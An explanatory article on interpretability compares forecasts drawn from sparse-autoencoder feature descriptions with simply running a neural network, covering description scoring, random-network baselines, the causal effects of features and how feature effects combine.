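# Forecasting how a trained neural network will behave on unseen inputs: feature-level explanations compared with running the model

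## Explaining known examples and forecasting new ones

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so even the people who trained a network may be unable to tell what it will do with a new input. A forecast is a statement, made before the network runs on certain inputs, about what it will output or how often it will produce a particular kind of output. Developers need forecasts because no test covers everything that users will type.

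A forecast of a network's behaviour can draw on its record on other inputs or on its internals, which are studied in the field of interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define the field's goal as understanding a network well enough to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical ends. However, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability work often predicts the effects of altering a network's internals, and rarely its outputs on unseen data.

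### What a network computes

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. These change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Finally, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

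Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds its result to a running total for each token, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ essentially as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the attention part moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's list separately. The activation at any depth is therefore a sum of everything the earlier layers have written, and an interpreter has to pull that sum apart.

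Neurons, the single positions in an MLP's list of numbers, are poor units for breaking down a network's computation, though they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

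One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five made-up input properties into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were usually present, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when each was mostly absent. The overlap caused interference, in which one property switching on looked like others switching on faintly.

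Superposition is still only a hypothesis for why large models have polysemantic neurons, as Barez and colleagues stress. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example in which polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. A model has one on-off neuron, and its inputs have four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated properties, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

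### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

If neurons are the wrong units, directions may be better ones. A feature, in the usage followed from here on, is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept or function. The most widely used tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

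$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \text{(encode)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} \qquad \text{(decode)}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$ and holds one number per feature, measuring how strongly that feature is present. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $f$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero.

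A hand-built example shows why this works and what it depends on. Suppose a network has to store three properties of a text in only two numbers. It gives them directions 120 degrees apart: Korean text is (1, 0), an academic citation is (−0.5, 0.87) and an HTTP request is (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes for all three properties, and a value of −0.5 could mean a citation or a request. Now suppose the encoder has no bias terms and takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. Korean text of strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

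| Present in the text | Activation $x$ | Features $f$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Korean and a citation, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, strength 1 each | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When one property is present, the encoder recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it identifies both but at half their strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. Real dictionaries work in far more dimensions, but they also assume that few features are present at once.

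In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

### How a feature gets its description

An SAE produces numbered directions without names. To find out what feature 31,164,353 in the largest of those dictionaries responds to, Templeton and colleagues ran a large collection of text through the model and ranked the passages by how strongly they activated the feature. The top passages all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates the same inference with two other features. One is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra",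 which suggests mathematics. The other is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors.

With millions of features, another language model reads the passages and writes a short text on what they have in common, called the feature description. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated the cost of describing 1.5 million features of the older model GPT-2 at about 1,300 US dollars, compared with about 200,000 using earlier methods. Methods have also become less dependent on the strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of these and five more from each quarter of the activation range.

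However good the sampling, a description made this way summarizes cases already seen, so its content depends on which cases those were. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction, depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Kim and colleagues note that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to check a description against, and descriptions of the same feature by different models often contradict one another.

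Researchers usually test a feature's description on new text by giving both to a language model, which guesses how active the feature will be on each sample (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). The description's score is the correlation between these guesses and the actual activations. This procedure forecasts the feature's activation, but a correct forecast does not show what the model will then write. A high score can also overstate how well a description explains a feature. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. OpenAI interprets such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour.

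Bricken and colleagues had said that a useful description of a feature should also hold up on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial or unusual examples made to test it. It should also agree with what the feature does later in the network.

### Three kinds of forecast

People who say they can predict a model's behavior may mean different things. Suppose a company trains a network to send each customer message to its billing team or its technical team.

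A forecast about a single output predicts what the model will do with one given input, such as sending a particular message to billing. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one run shows whether the forecast was right. Some models choose their words partly at random, so their output can differ between runs. The forecaster then has to give a probability, and a single result cannot refute a forecast of 90 per cent. To test such forecasts, a judge has to collect many of them and check whether about nine in ten came true.

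A forecast of a rate, such as 20 per cent of next month's messages going to billing, is about a population of inputs. It means little unless the forecaster specifies the population and how large an error to allow. That allowance must at least cover sampling variation. If the true rate is 20 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 messages will usually show a rate between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. An observed rate of 21 per cent is therefore no evidence against the forecast, while 30 per cent would refute it.

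A forecaster can predict which rule a network will follow on a new kind of input, for example that it will still sort messages by subject when they begin to arrive by voice transcription. This forecast is correct only if the network follows the predicted rule on messages where other plausible rules would give different answers. Success on messages where all the rules agree doesn't show which one the network is following. The forecaster should also state in advance how many exceptions are allowed, because otherwise any failure could be dismissed as noise.

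A forecaster who is good at one of these is not necessarily good at the others. One forecaster might predict the 20 per cent figure exactly but be wrong about which messages make it up. Another may identify the rule correctly but misjudge the rate badly because customers started writing about different things.

### When known cases fit two rules

Imagine that the company's archive contains only messages like the first four below. Two rules would sort all of them correctly.

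| Message | If the rule is "is it about payment?" | If the rule is "does it mention a sum of money?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund my £30" | billing | billing |
| "You took £12.50 twice" | billing | billing |
| "The app crashes on start-up" | technical | technical |
| "I can't reset my password" | technical | technical |
| *New:* "My card was charged twice" | billing | technical |
| *New:* "The app froze when I typed £30" | technical | billing |

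The company cannot tell the rules apart by collecting more messages like those in the archive. Reading descriptions of the network's features may not help either. Suppose an SAE finds a feature that is active on the first two messages and inactive on the next two. A model asked to describe the feature might well label it "messages about payment", but "messages containing a sum of money" fits the same evidence equally well. A forecaster who trusts the wrong label will get both new messages wrong. Running the network on either message would show immediately how it handles that message.

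The invented archive has real counterparts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a very good predictor of cancer in the training pictures. The ink would be missing in a clinic that runs the network before a doctor has judged the lesion.

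In that case the training data favored the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues studied a less familiar problem they call underspecification, in which the data support several rules equally well and chance determines which one the model learns. They trained models repeatedly with the same design and the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in every application the team tried, from medical imaging to language processing.

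Ordinary test data are in-distribution, meaning they are drawn in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs systematically. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) writes this as a test distribution $P_{OOD} \neq P_{ID}$ and notes that on such data a previously predictive clue "may become irrelevant or misleading".

An unseen input can still be in-distribution. A fifth message asking for a £9 refund would be new to the company's network but ordinary, and both rules handle it. Problems arise when naming a sum no longer coincides with writing about payment, for example because a new web form strips out numbers. Knowing only that an input is out-of-distribution therefore doesn't help a forecaster much. The forecaster also needs to know what has changed and whether any rule the network might be following depends on it.

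D'Amour and colleagues describe a good result on held-out data as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Such a result can support some forecasts of how often a behavior will occur on that distribution, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on other distributions or on any particular input.

Studying a model's internals could still help. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical behaviour on every test may compute their answers differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut. In that case, the difference exists in the weights and activations before any input reveals it, and a good enough analysis could find it. Li and colleagues did this with small networks that classify strings of brackets. Such an analysis needs evidence that distinguishes the candidate rules while their outputs still agree, so a description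 that fits both rules is not enough.

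## From a feature's description to its effect on a new input

To forecast an output from a single feature, a forecaster has to predict whether the feature will fire (take a value above zero) on the new input, and how it will affect the output if it does. Suppose the company that sorts customer messages uses a feature labelled "messages about payment" to forecast that "My card was charged twice" will go to billing. The forecast assumes that the feature will fire on this message, as its label suggests, even though the message names no amount. It also assumes that the feature pushes messages towards billing, and either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

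### Scoring a description on held-out text

Simulation scoring, the usual test in which a language model guesses a feature's activations from its description, is slow and expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper yes-or-no tests. In detection, the model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about 590 US dollars by detection and 680 by fuzzing, compared with at least 3,600 by simulation.

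The choice of test passages matters as much as the method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, and two language models test each other's descriptions. Some test passages are deliberately hard because the feature does not fire on them but another feature with a similar direction does, so a description that is too broad will fail on them.

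Even a fair test can overstate how well a description predicts when a feature fires, because features rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages where it fired and 100 where it did not, but in ordinary text a feature fires in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose a description lets the judge recognise 90 per cent of the passages where the feature fires and reject 90 per cent of the others. The judge would score 90 per cent on the balanced test. But in 10,000 ordinary passages, only one of which makes the feature fire, the judge would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one in 1,100 of its predictions that the feature fires would be right.

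Descriptions can also miss passages in which a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples are good at ruling passages out but overlook many in which the feature fires weakly. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths catch more of the weak cases but tend to be too vague. Descriptions typically get modest scores for predicting activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of standard descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public library of features, on Llama-3.1-8B. Predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

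Some scores are weak evidence about the quality of a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2. Because of how the software builds these tests, passages where the feature is inactive contain 3.6 marked tokens on average, while passages where it is active contain 1.9. A rule that ignores the description and only counts marked tokens, given the number in the inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 96.9 per cent, averaged over the two kinds of passage. Language models that read the descriptions reached 83.8 per cent. Chen found no sign that these models were counting marks, and does not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Scores still need a control, such as giving the judge another feature's description. On passages cut from natural text at random points, one judge's guesses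 had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had a wrong one, which is good evidence that the descriptions are informative.

The score of a single feature's description is also of little use to a forecaster until someone has repeated the test on fresh draws of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing arbitrary choices, such as which activating examples the software drew. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but scores of individual features did not. In a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

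All these tests use text similar to the text behind the description, but an unfamiliar input may be different. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave outside the training distribution. A feature may also detect only part of a concept that was absent from the training data. More encouragingly, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on activations from text, yet the features also responded to images. One feature for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of the subject and on vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues called these observations very preliminary, and a few successful examples are not enough to estimate how often a feature will carry over.

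### High scores from untrained networks

If a good score meant that a feature reflected something the network had learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on copies with random weights, then had a language model describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

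In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. For the largest model, the fuzzing results overlapped at many layers. The test could still produce low scores, since they dropped close to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual list of numbers.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to its input. The word "return" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a direction that is active mainly on "return". Such a feature is very easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Activation tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens in the random networks, while the spread grew with depth in the trained networks, as one would expect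 if later layers held more abstract features. Heap and colleagues offer toy models of how randomness could preserve or even create this structure, but they do not establish the cause.

The features of trained models may still be useful despite this result. The difference in spread suggests that training adds something the scores don't measure, and the gap in scores was wider in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. But the experiment shows that a high score doesn't imply knowledge of the output. A forecaster could predict perfectly when a feature of a random network will fire and still know nothing useful about the text the network produces, which is gibberish.

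### Features that fire without changing the output

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to intervene on it. They can steer the network by adding the feature's direction to its activations, or ablate the feature by removing it, and then see what changes.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents do interpretability research. In one case, several agents had to find a feature for Portuguese. Some submitted features that were active on Portuguese text but had no effect when used for steering on six test instructions. Others found feature 41424, which made the model answer in fluent Portuguese even when the instruction was to do arithmetic or write a poem. Someone who had only seen when these features fire might have expected the same effect from all of them.

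*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which influence its output. One feature fires strongly on tokens such as "primary" and scores high as an input feature (0.82), but strong steering with it only makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, although its firing has no simple description and its detection score is only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Across the features they tested, those with better fuzzing scores had effects on the output that were slightly harder to describe.

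Correlations in ordinary text cannot settle the matter, because features rarely vary one at a time. When the payment feature fires, features for complaints, banks and polite requests may fire with it, and any of them could be sending the message to billing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the distinction precise. If $H$ is an activation, $F(H)$ a measure of the output and $\Delta(H)$ a small edit, the average effect of the edit is approximately

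$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how the output responds when the activation moves in any given direction. Fitting the output to a feature's activation across ordinary prompts gives a different number, which also includes the effects of anything else that tends to be active at the same time as the feature.

### Why a fixed direction has varying effects

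Even when a feature changes the output, its effect may vary from one input to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The study used three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12.

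For a prompt $c$, let $z^{(c)}$ be the list of feature values, $D$ the SAE's decoder, and $\phi^{(c)}$ the rest of the network, from layer 12 to the logits. The vector $e_j$ has a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The effect of removing feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\!\left(D(z^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} e_j)\right) - \phi^{(c)}\!\left(D(z^{(c)})\right)$$

The result has one number for every token in the vocabulary. A negative number means the feature had been supporting that token. Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, because comparing against the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

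At layer 12, removing the feature always changes the activation in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how strongly the feature fired. How the later layers transform that change depends on the rest of the prompt. For example, suppose that in a made-up network, a feature for Paris writes the value 1 into the residual stream. One later neuron adds ReLU(Paris + country − 1) to the logit of "France", and another adds ReLU(Paris + language − 1) to the logit of "French". Here "country" is 1 if the prompt asks for a country and 0 otherwise, and "language" is 1 if it asks for a language and 0 otherwise.

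| The prompt asks for | "France" logit with the feature, then without | "French" logit with the feature, then without | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a country | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | (−1, 0) |
| a language | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | (0, −1) |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The feature's output is the same in every row. A forecaster who had studied it only on questions about countries would conclude that it supports "France" and be wrong about the other two kinds of prompt. Real networks have many thousands of such neurons, and attention can also carry the feature's contribution to other tokens.

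### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the effects to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to a stable piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase.

To find value-like features, they used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and ran a search for the features that must be swapped to make the model answer "Japan" without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks: copying from sequences of random words, labelling lists of words, applying rules about invented things ("every storpist is a stopin") and translating single words. They kept features that were active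 on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and met a similar requirement across different groups of prompts. They regard translation as a mixed case because it also relies on vocabulary the model learned in training.

They then removed each feature in up to 64 prompts and compared the directions of the resulting logit changes. A feature counted as having one consistent direction if the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The changes for "country" and "language" in the made-up network have a similarity of 0 but lie in a single plane, and other classes cover such low-dimensional patterns. Between 40 and 59 per cent of the selected value-like features had too few usable effects to classify, and the shares below leave them out.

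| Pattern of logit changes | Value-like, ReLU (7,715 features) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) | Pointer-like, all three SAEs (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| One line, in both directions | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Several distinct directions | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| A shared space of two to eight dimensions | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 1.3% |
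| An average direction with low-dimensional variation around it | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Mostly one-dimensional but diffuse | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| No class supported | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 classified value-like features had one consistent direction. Low-dimensional patterns were much more common among value-like features than among pointer-like ones, as expected from the distinction between them. Copying "apple" requires raising a different logit from copying "car", so a feature that helps with both cannot always raise the same token's logit.

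The exact shares are uncertain, partly because the cutoff of 0.8 is strict. A feature with an average similarity of 0.7 would still be fairly dependable for many purposes. The large bottom row contains features for which the tests supported no pattern, not even a diffuse one. With the ReLU SAE, the search for value-like features selected 12,900, a fifth of the dictionary, so many of them probably have little to do with countries. All the data also come from one layer of one small model on highly structured prompts. But rays are so rare in every column that a different cutoff would have to raise their share greatly for a fixed direction to become the normal case.

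The features without a stable effect can still be important. In the labelling task, the model might learn from a prompt that lists containing "produce" and "smell" have the label "find", and then have to label a new list that contains both words among several irrelevant ones. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine pointer-like features of the TopK SAE together, on examples that the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at an average of 93.6 per cent over 20 random choices. None of the nine pointer-like features had one consistent direction. One stayed within a low-dimensional space, and the other eight were diffuse or fitted no class.

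This was the strongest result for that SAE. Across the twelve combinations of task and SAE, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points and always exceeded the average drop for the matched controls. Because the features were removed together, the results don't establish that each one is necessary, and how features combine is a separate problem. But they do show that a feature's causal importance is a different property from the stability of its effect, and a forecaster needs evidence for both.

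An effect that varies between prompts can still be predictable. The rule "raise the label that belongs to the trigger words" gives a different token for every prompt and could be right each time. Hoang and colleagues tested whether a fixed pattern in logit space describes a feature's effects, but not whether a person who knows the operation and reads the prompt could forecast each effect. For pointer-like features, the relevant test is the second one, and a description such as "active on lists of words" would not help a person make those forecasts.

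### Predicting effects from weights and connections

If descriptions of when a feature fires leave out its effect, one remedy is to read the effect from the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's direction by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the network's final activation into logits:

$$\ell_U^{\,i} = \text{FinalNorm}\!\left(W_{dec}^{(i)}\right) W_U$$

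FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this last step. The calculation ranks every token by how strongly the feature would promote it, without running any text through the model. For one feature of Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". A similar calculation with the encoder's weights estimates which input tokens activate a feature.

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models meet this criterion, with the highest shares in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from nearly zero in the first layers to over half in the last. These figures depend on the chosen thresholds, but interventions support the method. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer.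 The median change was between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features, which fired at the same position but whose top tokens did not form a coherent group.

Those tests used the prompt that activates each feature most strongly, so they provide less evidence about weak activations or unusual contexts. The calculation also skips every layer between the feature and the output. That matters most in the middle of a network, where *From Input to Output* (2026) found that neither a feature's inputs nor its projection onto tokens reliably describes its causal effect. Some features there may not promote any particular token. Liu and Deng identified features whose directions line up with the next layer's attention weights, and removing them shifted attention far more than removing matched features did. A forecaster who looked only for promoted tokens would miss this effect on attention.

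One way to account for the layers between a feature and the output is to look at which later features it feeds into. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a Claude model asked for the color of grass. Two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, fired on "green" and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The first fed into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for the numeric color codes used in web pages. This difference suggested that the second feature would matter when someone asked for the code for green. Suppressing it in that case did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

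This evidence is useful for forecasting because the connections suggested an effect on a prompt before anyone had observed it there. The accompanying test was less impressive. Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

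| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the right feature would rank about 2.8th on average with only the strongest examples and 2.4th with all the information, compared with 3rd by chance. So the standard description was barely better than guessing, and the connections helped modestly. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. The ranking of connections also depends on which features often fire together in ordinary data, which could change on unfamiliar inputs.

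Training a model to predict the results of interventions directly has produced higher scores. Li, Guo and colleagues took prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its own answer would change, and to what. It got both parts right in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without the training. These interventions replace whole activations in simple factual sentences, so the result may not hold for single features.

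### Checks before using one feature

The company can test its payment feature without waiting for real messages of the new kind. It should write several dozen messages about payment that name no sum, and several dozen that name a sum but concern something else. Recording the feature's activation on both sets will show whether the label or the rival reading, "messages containing a sum of money", is more accurate. The company also needs a realistic sample of ordinary messages to find out how often the feature fires when it should not.

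Next, the company should remove the feature on each message where it fires and measure the change in the billing logit minus the technical logit. The change should have the same sign in messages written in different styles and in the feature's strongest examples. Even if the sign agreed in thirty messages out of thirty, up to about 10 per cent of similar messages could still be exceptions. If the sign varies, the company needs to find out what it depends on and test that condition on fresh messages, because a condition chosen to fit the first thirty may fit them only by chance.

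The forecaster has to compare the feature's effect with the margin of the decision. If billing leads by 4 logits and removing the feature reduces the lead by 0.5, the message will go to billing with or without the feature, and the forecaster should look elsewhere in the network for an explanation. Finally, the company should write down what it would have predicted from the text of each message alone. Most people would guess that a message about payment goes to billing, and the feature is useful for forecasting only if it improves on that guess.

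## Why a long list of features does not add up to a forecast

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features. A person who read one feature description a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read them all. About 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Reading the descriptions of the remaining 12 million or so would still take about 98 years.

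A forecaster also has to consider features together, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. A dictionary of 65,536 features, roughly the size Hoang and colleagues studied, has about 2.1 billion pairs, which would take 18,000 years to read at the same pace. Most of these pairs don't matter for any one input, because few features fire at once. The Claude dictionary has fewer than 300 features active on each token, and therefore fewer than 45,000 active pairs. But the active pairs change from token to token, and attention lets a feature on one token affect what happens at another.

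### What automated reading leaves to do

Language models can now do most of the reading needed to describe features, and a large AI company can easily afford to have all 34 million described and tested. Describing them would cost about $29,000 at EleutherAI's rate. Testing the descriptions by detection would add about $200,000 at the rate Paulo and colleagues reported.

The company would then have a searchable catalogue. To use it on an untried message, a forecaster has to predict from the text alone which features will fire, and the usual checks on feature descriptions are weakest at testing this. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and text that strongly activated a feature almost always matched its description. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its description.

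The forecaster could avoid guessing by feeding the message to the network and recording the active features. This requires running every layer up to the one the SAE is applied to. For a short output, it would be simpler to run the remaining layers as well and read the answer.

Errors in the descriptions also accumulate. If 300 features fire on a token and the catalogue describes nine in ten of them correctly, 30 descriptions are wrong, and the forecaster doesn't know which. How much these errors affect the forecast depends on how the features' effects combine.

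### Testing whether effects add up

The effects of several features on a network's output need not add. If one feature raises the billing logit by 2 and another raises it by 1, the two together may not raise it by 3. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum, but the later layers of the network are not linear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how close combined effects come to the sum of the separate ones.

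For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the activation at one layer and one token and picked the 16 features that fired most strongly. They removed a random selection of the 16 and left everything else in the activation unchanged. If $S$ is the set of features they kept, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h}(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

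They ran the rest of the network on this activation and recorded one number, $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. On 256 of the subsets they fitted two formulas, the first a sum of single effects and the second with an extra term for each of the 120 pairs:

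$$a_1(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i \qquad\qquad a_2(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} \theta_{ij}$$

The other 128 subsets tested the predictions. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in $g$ that the best formula of each kind leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(S) - a_r(S))^2\right]}{\text{Var}\left[g(S)\right]}$$

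Here $r$ is 1 when the formula has only single effects and 2 when it includes pairs. A residual of 0 means the formula accounts for all the variation.

Suppose one feature in the company's network stands for payment and another for refund requests, and either one alone is enough to give billing a lead of 4 logits.

| Features kept | Measured lead | Best sum of single effects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
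| neither | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| payment only | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| refund only | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| both | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The measured leads have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. The best sum starts from 1 and adds 2 for each feature present. It is off by 1 in every row, so its mean squared error is 1 and SAR₁ is 1/3. A formula that starts from 0, adds 4 for each feature present and subtracts 4 when both are present fits perfectly, so SAR₂ is 0.

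Testing the features one at a time on the original message would have badly misled a forecaster. Removing either feature alone leaves the lead at 4, so each looks irrelevant, but removing both eliminates the lead. Ma and colleagues fitted their single-feature effects to many combinations of features, which gives the sum of those effects the best chance of being accurate. Adding up the results of separate removal tests could therefore be less accurate than their figures suggest.

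### Good sums for some behaviours and poor ones for others

The main experiments covered six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing two numbers, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In these 18 settings, the median SAR₁ was between 0.015 and 0.082, so a sum of single effects typically explained at least 92 per cent of the variation. Ma and colleagues also measured how well each formula ranked the test subsets by their effect, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect ordering.

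| Test | Single effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 18 settings | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Weakest of the 18 (choosing a pronoun, Llama-3.1 8B) | 0.961 | 0.994 |
| Steering, all MMLU-Pro questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |
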